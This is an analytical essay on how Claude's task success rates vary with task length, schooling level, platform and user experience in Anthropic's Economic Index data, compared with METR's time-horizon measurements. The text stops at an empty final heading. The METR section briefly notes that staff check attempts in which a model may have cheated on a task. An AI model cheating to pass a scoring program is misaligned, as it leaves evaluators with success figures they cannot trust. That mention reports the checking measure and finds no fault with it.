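Averaging can hide large differences within a task such as debugging, which ranges from one-line fixes to rebuilding a codebase. Suppose that 90 of 100 debugging conversations are half-hour fixes, of which 70% succeed, and ten are twenty-hour rebuilds, of which 30% succeed. Debugging then has an average length of about two and a half hours and a success rate of 66%. No job was close to that length, and the averages don't show the 40-point gap in success between fixes and rebuilds.

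Kinds of work also differ in ways other than task length, so the averages could give the wrong slope even if each extra hour lowered success by the same number of points in all of them. If Claude were especially good at the occupations with the longest tasks, the averages could show no decline even though success fell steeply with length within each occupation. If it were bad at them for reasons unrelated to length, the averages would exaggerate the decline.

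A few very long jobs can also distort an average. For example, the average of 99 one-hour conversations and one 400-hour conversation is almost five hours. The November 2025 study took the median for each O\*NET task, which extreme values barely affect, and reported an average of 1.4 hours per task. Using medians may explain some of the difference from the January report's 3.1 hours, although the samples also differed.

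Anthropic's public files include the median and standard deviation of human-only time for each O\*NET task, so outside researchers can see how widely the estimates vary and redo the comparison with medians. But the files list each task's times and successes separately, so researchers can't tell, for example, whether longer debugging jobs failed more often than shorter ones.

Anthropic can link estimated hours to success for individual conversations. Its March 2026 report used a regression to compare experienced and newer users within the same O\*NET task and type of request. The same regression, with estimated hours in place of experience, would show how much less often Claude succeeds at a long debugging job than at a short one.

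## How much does the success rate fall as tasks grow more complex?

Overall, Claude succeeded in 67% of Claude.ai conversations and 49% of API records. In each comparison of O\*NET tasks for which Appel and colleagues give figures, Claude succeeded less often on the more complex tasks.

| Platform | Measure of complexity | Less complex tasks | More complex tasks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | Schooling | 70% (below high-school level) | 66% (college level) | 4 points |
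| API | Human-only time | about 60% (under one hour) | about 45% (five hours or more) | about 15 points |

In chat, Claude's success rate fell from 70% on tasks below high-school level, such as answering basic questions about products, to 66% on college-level tasks, such as developing an analysis plan. On the API, it fell from about 60% on short tasks to 45% on long ones.

The table's rows differ in both platform and measure, so they don't show whether hours matter more than schooling. Appel and colleagues also plotted chat success against hours and found that it fell much more slowly than API success. The straight line they fitted to the chat data would reach 50% success at about 19 hours, compared with 3.5 hours for the API line.

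Based on these figures, the API line falls by roughly three points per hour, from about 60% at half an hour to 50% at 3.5 hours. If the chat line passes near the chat sample's averages of 3.1 hours and 67% success, it falls 17 points over the next 16 hours, or about one point per hour. Even if it were ten points higher at 3.1 hours, it would fall by less than two points per hour.

At one point per hour, making a chat task five hours longer would lower success by about five points, close to the four-point fall across schooling levels. The difference between the table's rows therefore probably comes more from the platform than from whether complexity is measured by length or schooling.

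API use also covers a narrower range of tasks, according to the web version of the report, and the common API tasks with high schooling levels include security analysis, software testing and code review. Some of the difference in slope may come from these tasks, and that part would remain if businesses did the same work in chat.

The 18-point gap between the platforms is larger than either fall in the table. API tasks succeeded less often despite being shorter on average. Appel and colleagues suggest that chat users do better because they can correct Claude as they go. A chart that mixed the two platforms could make success appear to rise with task length, even though it falls on each platform.

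### Does the success rate halve?

In chat, Claude's success rate falls from 70% on tasks below high-school level to 66% on college-level tasks, a relative drop of about 6%. On the API, the rate is a quarter lower for the longest tasks than for the shortest. Both drops are much smaller than the halving that some summaries of the report describe.

The mistake may come from The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, which reports the success rates correctly. The halving in its title refers to a forecast of economic growth. Appel and colleagues lowered that forecast by multiplying the time Claude saves on each task by its success rate on that task. Most of the cut therefore comes from Claude's failures at tasks of every kind, including easy ones. The cut would have been almost as large if Claude had succeeded equally often at easy and hard tasks.

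The true API success rate could still fall by half. If the classifier passed 90% of real successes and 30% of real failures, as in the earlier example, the measured rates of 60% and 45% would mean true rates of 50% and 25%.

### How the charts are built

The figures by schooling and hours come from charts that compare the averages for O\*NET tasks with at least 100 conversations each. Appel and colleagues sort the tasks by complexity, divide them into 20 equal groups, and plot each group's average complexity and success rate as a dot, so the leftmost dot covers the simplest 5% of tasks. They then fit a straight line to show the trend.

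Grouping tasks removes a lot of noise. If 1,000 tasks qualified, each dot would average 50 of them. With 100 conversations per task, the sampling error would fall from around nine points for a single task to a little over one for a dot.

Averaging also hides differences between tasks. Claude might succeed in 90% of attempts at one college-level task and 40% at another, and the dot would show only their average. So the dots can lie close to a line even when a task's complexity poorly predicts whether Claude will succeed at it.

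Each dot represents the same number of tasks, so it covers a narrow range of hours where tasks are common and a wide range where they are rare. API records average only 1.7 hours, so tasks of five hours or more probably make up just the last dot or two. Those few dots can strongly affect the slope of the line. A straight line also assumes that going from one hour to two lowers success as much as going from nine to ten, and there may be too few long tasks to test that assumption.

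The charts probably give each O\*NET task equal weight, however often people use Claude for it. If the API line were an ordinary regression fitted to all API records, each counted equally, it would pass through their averages of 1.7 hours and 49% success. Instead, it is at about 56% at 1.7 hours and doesn't fall to 50% until 3.5 hours.

One explanation is that Claude does worse on the most common API tasks than on other tasks of similar length. Fixing software errors accounts for one in ten API records, or about 100,000, but in an unweighted chart it would count no more than a task with 100 records. Another explanation is that Claude does badly on the rare tasks that the 100-conversation minimum leaves out.

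Outside researchers could test the first explanation by redrawing the charts with more weight on common tasks. Anthropic's public files list each O\*NET task's success rate, average hours, and number of conversations or records. A company that wants to know how likely its next API request is to fail needs the weighted version, though the unweighted one is more useful for comparing kinds of work.

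### Software and everyday life

Appel and colleagues also illustrate the link between difficulty and success with the software and everyday requests compared earlier. Claude succeeded at 78% of the everyday requests, which needed less time and schooling, and 61% of the software requests.

Sampling error is very small because the software group contains 147,984 conversations and the everyday group 26,460. Software conversations are common enough to affect the overall chat success rate, which would be 68% without them.

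The 17-point difference is much larger than you would expect from the charts. In chat, success falls by four points between tasks below high-school level and tasks at college level, which are at least about four years of schooling apart. At that rate of at most about one point per year, the 4.7-year difference between the two groups would account for around five points. The extra hour and a half of human-only time might add another one or two.

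Most of the gap must therefore come from something other than schooling and hours. One wrong character can stop code from running, while a meal plan can be useful even if one recipe is dull. Failures in code are also easier for the classifier to detect. Appel and colleagues chose these groups because they contrast, so the gap between them is larger than the typical gap between easier and harder requests.

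The two groups also show why a trend across kinds of task may not hold within any one kind. Suppose Claude succeeded at 61% of software requests and 78% of everyday requests, regardless of how much schooling they needed. A chart containing both groups would show success falling as schooling rose, but Claude would be no more likely to fail when a programmer brought it a harder problem.

Success might also fall on complex tasks if users left more of the work to Claude and checked it less. Appel and colleagues found that the share of automated use was about the same at every level of schooling, on both platforms. But chat users gave Claude slightly more autonomy on more complex tasks, so greater delegation might explain a small part of the decline in chat.

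Comparing users instead of tasks can reverse the pattern. In its March 2026 report, Anthropic found that the schooling level of chat prompts rose by almost a year for each year since the user had signed up. Longer-standing users succeeded more often, even though their prompts were more demanding.

### Countries and US states

Chat success falls with schooling across countries but rises with it across US states. The state result is no longer statistically significant once Appel and colleagues control for GDP per capita and eight features of how people used Claude, including the shares of work and coursework, how much autonomy users gave Claude, whether they could have done the task alone, and how long it would have taken them.

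Schooling may still make a difference within the US despite the loss of significance. The chart has at most 50 points, each a state average. Estimating the effects of schooling and nine other variables from so few points leaves a lot of uncertainty, especially when many of the variables rise and fall together. Human-only time also measures complexity, so controlling for it removes some of the variation in difficulty that the comparison is meant to capture.

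Differences between countries are also hard to interpret. Coursework makes up more of Claude's use in poorer countries, with the highest share in Indonesia. If Claude does better on coursework than on office work, a country with many students could have a high success rate even if its office workers got the same results as those elsewhere.

The two main measures of complexity also give opposite results for which countries use Claude for harder tasks. In countries that use Claude more per working-age person, prompts tend to require more schooling, but the tasks tend to take less time.

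### More speed, less reliability

Claude fails more often at complex tasks, but the time savings are also larger. In chat, the average speedup was ninefold for tasks at high-school level and twelvefold for those at college level. Appel and colleagues checked whether failures cancelled out this advantage, first by excluding tasks with low success rates and then by discounting each speedup by the chance of success. Tasks that needed more schooling still had larger speedups.

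Multiplying the published averages gives a similar result. A ninefold speedup at 70% success comes to 6.3, and a twelvefold speedup at 66% comes to 7.9. The 70% is for tasks below high-school level, while the ninefold speedup is for tasks at high-school level (12 years of schooling). Success at that level probably lies between 66% and 70%, which would put the first figure between 5.9 and 6.3.

The discount reduces the college-level advantage from a third to about a quarter. Anthropic also says in its summary that the trend is weaker but still holds after the adjustment. Success at college level would have to fall to about 53% to remove the advantage.

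Classifier errors could hide a fall that large. In the earlier example, where the classifier is ten points more lenient on college-level failures, the true success rates are 67% and 52%. The discounted speedups would then be almost the same, at 6.0 and 6.2.

The result also depends on what happens after a failure. Multiplying speedup by success rate counts a failed task as no gain, but it leaves out the time someone then spends doing the work by hand, which can be much longer than the time spent with Claude.

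With a twelvefold speedup, 100 college-level tasks that would each take an hour without AI take 8 hours and 20 minutes with Claude. If 34 fail and someone has to redo them from scratch, the total rises to just over 42 hours. The same calculation for 100 easier one-hour tasks, assuming a ninefold speedup and 30 failures, gives about 41 hours. The overall speedup is about 2.4 in both cases, so the harder tasks lose their advantage.

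The ranking reverses for the software and everyday groups. The table below shows each group's speedup, which is the average human-only time divided by the average time with Claude. The last two rows assume that someone redoes every failed task by hand, and that long tasks within a group fail no more often than short ones.

| | Developing software | Managing everyday life |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 3.3 hours | 1.8 hours |
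| Time with Claude | 15.8 minutes | 14.7 minutes |
| Success rate | 61% | 78% |
| Speedup | 12.5 | 7.3 |
| Speedup multiplied by success rate | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Speedup if failures are redone by hand | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Hours saved per conversation if failures are redone by hand | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Claude speeds up software tasks more than everyday tasks if failures add no extra time, but less if people must start again after a failure. Even then, Claude saves more hours per software conversation because the tasks are longer to begin with.

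Real failures probably fall between these assumptions. A programmer may need two minutes to fix a script with one bug, but an afternoon to replace one that Claude built around a misunderstanding. The classifier can mark both as failures, so the success rate doesn't measure how much work is left for the user.

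## Why is the success rate higher in chat than through the API, and how do users' choices affect it?

Appel and colleagues suggest that the 18-point gap between chat (67%) and the API (49%) may arise because chat users can correct Claude as they go. But the two platforms also differ in the tasks people bring, how much of a job each record contains, and how much evidence the classifier has.

### The mix of tasks

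Businesses use the API heavily for programming. According to Appel and colleagues, computer and mathematical tasks make up 52% of API records and 36% of chats, though an earlier chapter of their report gives 46% and 34%. Claude succeeds less often at programming than at most other tasks, so the larger share of programming should lower the API's success rate.

The API's larger share of programming probably doesn't lower its success rate by much. Chats about developing software succeeded 61% of the time. If that rate held for all computing tasks in chat, the other chats would have had to succeed about 70% of the time to give the overall rate of 67%. Applying these two rates to the API's mix of tasks gives 65.5%, so the extra programming would explain about 1.5 points of the 18-point gap between chat and the API. Even if Claude failed at every computing task and succeeded at everything else,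 the API's 16-point larger share of computing tasks would lower its success rate by only 16 points.

Smaller categories might matter more. For example, educational tasks make up 16% of chats but only 4% of API records, and Claude may be especially good at explaining coursework. Outside researchers could use Anthropic's public files to check how much the mix of tasks matters, by weighting each O\*NET task's success rate in chat by the task's share of API traffic. If the result stayed near 67%, the mix would explain little of the gap. Differences within a task could still contribute, such as chat users asking about a single function while businesses send Claude whole codebases.

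### Judging one exchange at a time

An API record covers only one exchange, so the classifier may count unfinished work as a failure. For example, if a program asks Claude to fix a bug, Claude may reasonably start by opening a file to look for it, but the record ends before Claude can fix it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, produces many records of this kind. According to Anthropic's March 2026 report, Claude Code splits coding work into smaller API calls, which the Index labels as separate tasks. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that users typically gave about four prompts per session and that each prompt led to around ten actions by Claude. If every action took one API call, a session would leave about 40 records, most of them showing unfinished work.

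Unfinished records would have to be very common to explain the whole gap. Suppose complete API exchanges succeeded 67% of the time, as chats did, and the classifier counted only 30% of unfinished ones as successes. Nearly half of all API records would then have to be unfinished to bring the average down to 49%. Even if the classifier counted none of them as successes, they would have to make up more than a quarter of the records. Appel and colleagues say only that some records come from mid-session. Claude Code accounted for a large share of the API sample by February 2026, but its share in November may have been smaller.

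Automatic retries can also lower the API's success rate even when every job eventually succeeds. For example, a program might have Claude write a function, test it, and try again whenever the tests fail. If each attempt has a 49% chance of passing, the program needs about two attempts per function. It always ends up with working code, but about half of its API records are failures. A person who did the same thing in chat would leave one record, probably a success.

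The classifier may also miss more successes on the API, where it has no user confirmation that an answer worked. If Claude truly succeeded at 62% of tasks on both platforms, and the classifier wrongly counted 30% of failures as successes on both, it would produce the published rates by recognising 90% of successes in chat but only 61% on the API. That difference is large, so missing evidence more likely explains part of the gap than all of it.

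Anthropic could test whether later turns explain the gap by having Claude judge each chat twice, once from only the first prompt and reply and once from the whole conversation. If the first exchanges scored close to 67%, later turns could not explain the gap. If they scored close to 49%, later turns would matter, either because they improve the work or because they help Claude recognise success.

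### Do extra turns help?

If chats started out with the API's 49% success rate, users would have to turn about 35% of the failures into successes to reach chat's 67%. Users do take many turns on some tasks. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic found that the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Work conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations had about 1.5 times as many turns as those matched to the lowest-paid third. But users may take more turns because the earlier answers were bad, so the number of turns doesn't show whether the extra turns help.

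The Claude Code study offers more direct evidence, because Anthropic separately examined sessions that ran into trouble, such as a failed test or a frustrated user. About 80% of these sessions still ended in at least partial success when the user seemed to have at least an intermediate grasp of the subject, compared with 60% for novices. So people and Claude often recover from trouble, though partial success is a lenient standard. Only 4% of novices' troubled sessions and 15% of experts' met the study's strictest standard, which required solid evidence such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation.

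Controlled experiments seem at first to show the opposite. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split the instructions for each of 600 tasks into small pieces. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. In one arithmetic problem, the user first asks only how long before a boy is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add how many snowballs he makes in an hour, how many he wants and how fast they melt.

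Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models. On average, the models did 39% worse when they received the instructions in pieces over several messages than when they received them in full in one message. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate fell from 78% to 66% on writing code and from 94% to 35% on database queries. Rewording the instructions accounted for little of the loss, because the models kept about 95% of their original performance when the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list.

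The models tended to answer too early, guess the missing details and then build on those guesses even after the user supplied the facts. They also became much less consistent. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times per model, and the gap between a model's best and worst runs on the same task more than doubled, while the best runs got only 16% worse.

These results are compatible with Appel and colleagues' explanation, because Laban and colleagues compare a conversation with a complete request. Someone who opens a chat with an incomplete request still gains from being able to add to it, since a model that had only the first snowball message could not work out the answer, but they would have done better still by giving all the details at the start. Developers can test and refine an API prompt before they use it thousands of times, so API requests may be more complete than the average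 opening message in a chat. If so, the API has an advantage here, which makes the 18-point gap harder to explain.

The simulated users were also unusually passive. They supplied the next detail but did not object when the model made a wrong assumption. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this passivity is the main problem, because models treat a user's silence as agreement. In its version of the experiment, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from over 90% to 49%, then recovered to 73% when another model rewrote each conversation as one complete request. A tool that retrieved facts from earlier turns barely helped GPT-4o-mini, the only model it was tried on, so forgetting doesn't seem to be the main cause.

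Chat users can do this rewriting themselves. When Laban and colleagues ended conversations with a message that repeated every detail, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 59% to 77%. That was below the 93% it achieved when given the full instructions from the start, perhaps because its earlier mistakes were still in the conversation.

Newer models handle some kinds of conversation better. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) simulated users who added details, changed their minds and switched between related tasks. After six such changes, GPT 5.5's accuracy on school-level maths problems fell from 99% to 80.5%. Two added details alone lowered accuracy by only three points, while two task switches lowered it by 11.5. On a test of 50 bugs from real software projects, GPT 5.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 80%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 86% to 84%, a difference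 of one bug.

Conversation still reduced accuracy substantially on some harder tasks. Two added details reduced GPT 5.5's accuracy on a web research test from 65% to 46%. Tack and colleagues also found that withholding background information from a set of database questions reduced GPT 5.5's accuracy by 3.6% when it received each question all at once and by 9% in conversation. If Claude behaves similarly, extra turns alone should make success fall faster with difficulty in chat than on the API. Appel and colleagues found a slower fall in chat, so real users may be correcting Claude in ways the simulated users don't, or choosing their hard tasks more carefully.

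Studies with other kinds of questions also find losses, but the cause is less clear. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's average score fell from 75 on the first question to 59 on the second, and Claude Haiku lost 25 points by the third. Part of the drop may be because follow-up questions are harder than opening ones. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before they answer. For some of them, much of the loss came from rewording the question as conversational clues rather than from spreading those clues over several turns.

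Appel and colleagues also suggest that conversation helps by breaking complex tasks into smaller steps. But splitting a task can lower accuracy. In *The Decomposition Tax* (2026), three recent models were on average 23 percentage points less accurate on a set of maths problems when the work was split across a chain of model calls than when one call did all of it. Three older models lost 34 points. An automated chain can carry an early mistake into every later step, while a chat user has a chance to catch it. Such chains may also partly explain the API's lower success rate.

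Developers may also reduce the harm from conversation by training models to handle it, as the self-teaching method in *Found in Conversation* (2026) aims to do. For now, the experiments suggest that extra turns help when the user notices a mistake and says so clearly, but spreading the same information over several messages makes the results worse.

### Which tasks people bring

Both success rates are also subject to a selection effect, because people choose which tasks to give Claude. If they mostly avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, its success rate will be higher than it would be on all the tasks they could have given it.

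Suppose there are 100 ten-hour tasks that people could bring to Claude, and Claude can do 30 of them. Users have a rough idea of which ones will work, so they bring only 40, of which 25 succeed. The observed success rate is 62.5%, although Claude can do only 30% of the 100 tasks. The users' judgment is far from perfect, since they bring 15 tasks that fail and leave out five that would have worked, but their choices still more than double the success rate.

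Now suppose a better model can do 50 of the 100 tasks. Users hear that it is good and bring it 80, of which 45 succeed. The observed success rate falls to 56%, even though the new model completes almost twice as many tasks for its users. Appel and colleagues warn that a better model won't necessarily have a higher success rate in usage data. The research group METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same fixed set of tasks.

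The change can also be hard to see in the data because people may bring harder versions of the same O\*NET task, such as fixing a whole program instead of a single function.

People also weigh the time a task could save against the time they would lose if Claude failed. If it takes 15 minutes to explain a task to Claude and check the result, a ten-hour task is worth trying even with a 5% chance of success, because that chance saves half an hour on average. A 20-minute task is worth trying only if the chance is above 75%. Users who reasoned this way would bring short tasks only when they expected success, but long tasks even when they expected failure. Success would then fall with task length even if Claude were equally good at short and long tasks. Selection can therefore exaggerate a decline, as it does here, or hide a real one, as in the earlier example, where users screened out most of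 the long tasks that would fail.

Users' choice of tasks probably affects the success rate differently on the two platforms. Appel and colleagues suggest that API customers pick tasks that are easy to automate, while chat users pick ones that benefit from back-and-forth. A company that found Claude was bad at reading its invoices would presumably stop sending them, which should raise the API's success rate. But a company whose software catches errors automatically may not mind if half the attempts fail, since each attempt costs little.

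Some evidence suggests that people do bring more ambitious work over time. In the Claude Code study, Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace and found that the average value rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. The increase was 43% for building new software and 32% for fixing it. Success rates in sessions that produced code also rose over this period, even as the estimated value of the work increased. The price estimates are rough, though, and expensive work is not always difficult.

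Users' choice of platform also affects success rates. In its March 2026 report, Anthropic found that coding was moving from Claude.ai to the API. Since August 2025, the share of computer and mathematical tasks had fallen by 18% in chat and risen by 14% on the API. Because software chats succeed less often than average, this shift would slightly raise the chat success rate even if Claude hadn't improved.

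### Do people get better at using Claude?

The March report also has the best evidence so far on how much the user affects success. In conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026, people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was about 3 points when comparing users on the same task and type of request, and 4 with all of Anthropic's controls.

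The report's summary instead gives the advantage as 10%. A 10% advantage would equal five percentage points only if newer users succeeded about half the time, which seems low given the 67% average in November. The smaller figures are the better guide because they come from the regressions.

The drop from 5 points to 3 suggests that about two points of the advantage come from the tasks people bring. This is surprising because longer-standing users bring prompts that require more schooling, and such prompts usually succeed slightly less often. The requests most typical of these users include AI research and revising manuscripts, while newer users more often ask for haikus, sports scores or ideas for party food. Longer-standing users may have learned which demanding tasks Claude does well. Adding the remaining controls, for model, type of use and country, raises the advantage to 4 points, so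 differences in these factors had on balance made it look smaller.

One of Anthropic's explanations is that people learn through use how much background to give, how to spot a bad answer and what to say next. People who have used Claude for longer go back and forth with it more and are less likely to hand over a whole task with little further input. This fits the idea that correcting Claude raises success in chat.

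Experienced users may also have a higher success rate because less successful users quit, even if nobody learned anything. Suppose 100 people sign up and use Claude for the same kind of task. Half explain themselves well and succeed 75% of the time, while the other half succeed 61% of the time, so the average for new users is 68%. If 30 of the less successful half give up within six months, the average for the remaining 70 people is 71%, three points higher, even though each person succeeds as often as before. Comparing people within the same task doesn't remove this survivorship bias, because everyone in the example has the same task.

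Early adopters may also have been more technical from the start, and someone who can already describe a software fault precisely will get better help from Claude. Anthropic controls for what people do with Claude and where they live, but not for their general ability or knowledge of the subject.

Users' knowledge of the subject seems to matter. For the Claude Code study, Anthropic had Claude rate how expert each user appeared to be at the task. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert if the task is a script for reconciling accounts. Anthropic then compared sessions from the same month with the same kind of work, subject and estimated value, and took account of whether the user worked in software. Sessions with novices met the strictest standard of success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. Most of the gain came between novice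 and intermediate.

But Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around, which depends partly on how the session went. A user struggling because Claude had misunderstood the problem might look like a novice. This could make the link between expertise and success seem stronger than it is.

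Other biases could make the effect of practice look too small. Longer-standing users may bring harder versions of the same task, which would lower their success rate. The comparison group also includes people who joined five months earlier and may already have gained most of the benefit of practice. The true effect could therefore be smaller or larger than the four-point advantage.

Anthropic could separate these explanations by following the same people over time. If those who stayed for six months were already four points more successful in their first week than those who later quit, survivorship would explain the advantage. If both groups started out equally successful and those who stayed then improved, learning would be more likely. Anthropic would also have to account for improvements in Claude, for example by comparing their results each month with those of people who had just joined.

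### Choosing a stronger model

Users can also improve their chances of success by picking a more capable model. In the March report, Opus was the most capable class of Claude model and Sonnet was the default in chat. Paying Claude.ai users chose Opus for 55% of computer and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones, compared with 51% overall.

Users also chose Opus more often for better-paid work. For every extra $10 in the hourly wage of the people who normally do a task, Opus's share of conversations rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and 2.8 points on the API. At those rates, a task from a $70-an-hour job would be 7.5 points more likely to go to Opus in chat than one from a $20-an-hour job, and 14 points more likely on the API. API customers pay for each use, so they have more reason to save the expensive model for work that needs it.

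A better model can look worse if users give it harder tasks. Suppose Opus succeeds at 80% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and Sonnet at 75% and 50%. If four fifths of Opus's tasks are hard and four fifths of Sonnet's are easy, Opus's overall success rate is 64% and Sonnet's is 70%, although Opus is better at both kinds. The actual difference between the two models' tasks is much smaller, so the distortion should be too.

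Users' choice of model can also affect how much success falls as tasks get more complex. If people give their hardest tasks to the strongest model, success will fall less than it would with any one model. Most conversations in November ran on Sonnet 4.5, which limits how much model choice could have affected the January report's figures. It could matter more in later samples, especially when comparing products. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic found that Opus handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations.

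## What do the 3.5-hour and 19-hour figures mean, and how do they compare with METR's?

The lines that Appel and colleagues fitted reach 50% success at a task length of 3.5 hours on the API and about 19 hours in chat. The research group METR had measured about two hours for the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

METR calls this length the 50% time horizon. Its method differs from Anthropic's at almost every step, so the three numbers can't be compared directly.

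### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests what AI models can do. It introduced the time horizon in March 2025 to express a model's ability in familiar units. The hours measure how long tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page it updates with new results, explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore doesn't need to work for two hours.

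METR gives every model the same set of tasks, which numbered 170 at first and 228 from January 2026. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, such as writing a function or training a program to sort data into categories. Each task comes with full instructions and a program that scores the result. METR doesn't count a batch of small jobs as a long task, so a thousand one-hour maths problems would count as a one-hour task.

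METR then pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate instead.

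Next, METR connects the model to software tools and has it attempt each task six times. The model works alone and can take many steps, such as running its code and fixing the errors. The scoring program marks each attempt pass or fail, and METR's staff check any attempt in which the model may have cheated.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. In the form that METR (2026) uses in a note on its modelling, the predicted success rate on a task of length *t* is:

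success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, so each doubling of length divides the odds of success by the same factor.

If *h* is two hours and *β* is 1, the model would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. METR also publishes the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which in this example is half an hour.

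A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. METR measured a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### METR's figures for Claude and newer models

METR's two-hour figure for Sonnet 4.5 is imprecise. In a January revision of its estimates, METR (2026) listed the original result as 122 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 59 to 252 minutes. Anthropic's figure of 3.5 hours (210 minutes) falls inside that interval. When METR ran the same tasks on new testing software, its estimate rose to 164 minutes.

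Newer models have much longer horizons. Appel and colleagues cite METR's estimate of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR revised from 289 to 320 minutes after adding tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for its successor, Opus 4.6, as about 12 hours. METR published an update with new tasks in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

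| Model | METR's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0 hours | 1.0 to 4.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | not given in the news report |

If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 20 times Sonnet 4.5's, though METR changed its tasks between the two measurements. Faisal reports that the horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Anthropic's figures come from November 2025 and mostly from Sonnet 4.5, so they are weak evidence of how long a task current models can handle.

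METR warns against taking the longest horizons literally. In January 2026, 31 of its tasks were eight hours or longer, but it had measured human times for only five of them. No task was longer than 30 hours. When METR tried other reasonable curves in March, some lowered the horizon estimates for recent models by up to 35%. In May it added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

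The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was partly a response to this problem. Its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Models did worse on the judgment tasks. For example, METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

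*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis published on LessWrong, also found that the horizons are sensitive to the human times. It calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, giving Sonnet 4.5 a range of 53 minutes to 4.7 hours. Taking account of failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The growth trend changed much less, with the doubling time shifting by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

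The choice of tasks matters at least as much. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the same idea to a different set of machine-learning tasks and gives 38 hours for Opus 4.6, about three times METR's figure. For GPT-5 it gives 14.5 hours, four times METR's revised estimate of 3.6 hours. So even two benchmarks with fixed tasks can differ by more than METR and the API data do for Sonnet 4.5.

Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that difficulty barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

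### How Anthropic got 3.5 and 19 hours

Appel and colleagues fitted a straight line, rather than METR's curve, to the average success rates of O\*NET tasks plotted against task length in hours on a linear scale. They then found the task length at which the line crossed 50%.

On the API, the line crosses 50% success at 3.5 hours. The data include tasks that average five hours or more, where success is roughly 45%, so 3.5 hours is within the range of task lengths that Appel and colleagues observed. In chat, measured success is still well above 50% on the tasks they plotted. They got 19 hours by extending the line past those tasks, which assumes that success keeps falling at the same pace.

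Both figures depend heavily on the shape of the line. Neither Anthropic nor METR has published the calculations below, which use only the rounded numbers in Appel and colleagues' report.

If API success is 60% at half an hour and 45% at five hours, a straight line between those points crosses 50% at 3.5 hours, as Anthropic's line does. The type of curve METR uses, drawn through the same points, crosses 50% at about 2.3 hours. Much of the difference between Anthropic's API figure and METR's two hours could therefore come from the choice of curve. This comparison is rough, because "under one hour" and "five hours or more" are ranges, and the result depends on the exact task lengths within them.

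The chat figure is far more sensitive. Suppose again that the chat line passes through the sample's averages of 3.1 hours and 67% success, so that it falls by about one point per hour. A second line could have the same value and slope at 3.1 hours but fall by the same amount for each doubling of length. The two lines stay within two points of each other between one hour and six, but the second doesn't reach 50% until about 520 hours, or 13 working weeks.

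The example shows that two lines can fit short tasks about equally well and still give estimates 27 times apart when extended to long ones. It doesn't show that Claude can do 13 weeks of work in a chat.

A straight line also gives impossible results if you extend it far enough. The API line would reach 0% success at about 18.5 hours and then become negative. METR's curve never falls below zero, though METR regards its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Anthropic's 19-hour figure is above that limit and is based on much weaker data.

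### Why the measurements differ

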